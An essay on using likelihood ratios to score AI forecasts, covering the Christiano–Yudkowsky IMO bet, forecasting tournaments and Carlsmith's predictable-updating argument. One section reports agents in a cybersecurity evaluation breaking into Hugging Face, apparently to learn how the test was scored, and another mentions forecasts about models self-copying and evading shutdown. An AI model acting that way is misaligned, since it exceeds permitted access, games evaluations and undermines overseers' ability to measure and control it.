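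In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if he won. A bit is a factor of two, the ratio of Yudkowsky's 16% forecast for an AI gold medal to Christiano's 8%. Each man represented a hypothesis about AI progress, so their forecasts were the likelihoods of a gold medal under the two hypotheses, and the ratio was on record before the event. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have favored Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1:1.

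Christiano also said that if an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those updates imply likelihood ratios of 2:1 and 2.3:1. Combined with his 8% probability of a gold medal, the first update means he thought gold was 12.8% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6.4% likely if it wasn't. It also commits him to dropping from 25% to 23.7% if no AI won gold. This is close to an ideal reputational bet because he gave all the numbers needed to check it.

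*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that systems from the two companies each scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, exactly the threshold for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had given 8% to an AI winning gold, which happened, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen in that contest. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got full marks a year later.

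Neither man appears to have published a revised probability after the medal, so nobody can check whether Christiano moved from 25% to 40%. A new figure would also have reflected three years of other news about AI.

The medal may already have been weak evidence when it came. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the contest, warned that some results would cause excitement but provide little information, since a Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

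This is consistent with Christiano's 2:1 ratio, which was for someone who knew only what he knew in early 2022. Suppose that by June 2025 a gold medal had become 75% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 65% likely if not. The medal would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.15:1, and forecasters should already have made the rest of the update. A ratio stated in advance therefore needs to include the date it was estimated, because anyone who applies it in full on the day of the result will count earlier news twice.

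### An incident without a before and after

An event much closer to the kind people fear happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

No forecaster seems to have published probabilities of catastrophe from just before and just after the break-in, though it seems an ideal event for estimating a likelihood ratio. The conditional forecasts from 2023 can't replace them, because the METR question also required self-copying and evading shutdown. People could also reasonably disagree about whether the break-in should raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. It showed that agents would break rules together on a large scale, but it also warned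 developers and governments while the damage was still limited.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities do get scored, and most have been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. A follow-up in September 2025 found superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

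Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were again the furthest off, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

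These people expected less change than there was, but a single low forecast doesn't show that they were conservative, because it doesn't reveal the prior behind it. Suppose the evidence for some breakthrough has a likelihood ratio of 5:1. A forecaster who starts at 2% and updates correctly will say 9%. Another who starts at 6% should reach 24%, but moves only to 9%. Both get the same bad score, but only the second is conservative. The first either had a prior that was too low or was unlucky.

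The misses are also weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. Someone who underestimates how quickly companies will spend money on computing power will be wrong about several benchmarks at once, which is closer to one mistake than four.

These scores also don't carry over neatly to catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said in advance that some kinds of progress would hardly worry them. Their median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved certain novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. A sceptic who was wrong about the speed of AI mathematics can therefore keep a low estimate of the risk and remain consistent with those forecasts. A critic has to argue that the stated ratio of 1.2:1 was too small, which no benchmark can settle.

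Forecasts about more distant events will take longer to score. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

### Updates that people can see coming

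In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses people who aren't very worried now but expect to be once they see more powerful AI. Carlsmith argues that if they can already predict the change, they should make it now. A coherent person's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now puts the risk at 1% can't coherently think there's more than a 2% chance that they will later put it at 50%.

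One sceptic in the 2023 project had put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred million. On a call, the participant said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The participant then realised, unprompted, that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and multiplied it by ten. Later the participant multiplied it by ten again, this time with "frankly very little in the way of logic".

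Carlsmith's rule applies to the average of someone's possible future estimates, so they can still think it likely that they'll become more worried. Someone at 20% might see a 90% chance of rising to 21% and a 10% chance of falling to 11%, which averages 20%. The rule only requires them to become somewhat less worried if the bad news doesn't come, as with the troops on the border. The worried group met this condition on the METR question, where its median would fall from 25% to about 23% if METR found nothing by 2030.

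The rule is useful because people can check it today, without waiting until 2100, but it tests only whether a forecaster's estimates are coherent. A forecaster who rates a clean safety test at 3.2:1 and one who rates it at 1.06:1 can both obey it.

### Does it help to ask for the ratio?

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers of the 2023 project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in policy debates already rely on implicit forecasts and rarely say where they are starting from. Giving numbers makes those forecasts and starting points explicit. The ratios implied by the METR question are more revealing than the forecasts themselves, because someone who knew only that Ume was at 60% and Kim at 0.02% would not guess that Ume would find the news reassuring and Kim would find it terrifying.

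*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, makes a related case against relying on a single probability of doom. It recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The answers distinguish weak evidence on both sides from strong evidence on both sides, which can produce the same probability. They describe the strength of the evidence, but they aren't likelihood ratios.

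The opposite worry is that stating a ratio makes a conclusion people already hold look more precise, and some examples from the 2023 project support it. Kim wrote that the METR finding would raise the risk about 100 times, but the move from 0.02% to 5% is a factor of 250. Rounding can distort small probabilities by that much, so the discrepancy may mean little. Another sceptic worked through Carlsmith's questions, which break the argument for catastrophe into steps, and got a figure about a hundredth of their earlier forecast. The gap between this person's two figures was half as large as the gap between the two groups. They settled on 0.1%, far closer to the earlier forecast than to the calculated figure. A third participant, Wesley, called one ten-minute forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who was judging.

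Rosenberg and colleagues checked the answers for coherence, asked people to revise impossible combinations, and dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts. But this check catches only gross errors. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the METR finding a probability of 1% can give catastrophe any probability up to 10% conditional on that finding and still pass. The implied likelihood ratio could therefore be anything up to 111:1 in favour of catastrophe.

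The order of the questions also made it easy to work backwards, because people gave their overall probability of catastrophe before their conditional forecasts and so knew the total they were adjusting. They may not have done so, and the long written arguments of people like Ume suggest that some had thought about the event itself. But with this design, we can't tell whether a given forecast was made that way or by working backwards.

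In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask some forecasters how likely a piece of evidence is if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and how likely if it isn't, before asking for an overall probability of catastrophe. They would ask other forecasters for the overall probability first, as is usual. If people fit their ratios to their conclusions, the second group's ratios should depend more on its forecasts. No study of AI risk appears to have done this, or to have compared the ratios forecasters state directly with the ones their probabilities imply. For example, Kim's answers imply that METR would find these abilities by 2030 in a quarter of the futures that end in an AI catastrophe and in about one in a thousand of the others, but nobody seems to have asked Kim whether those figures sounded right.
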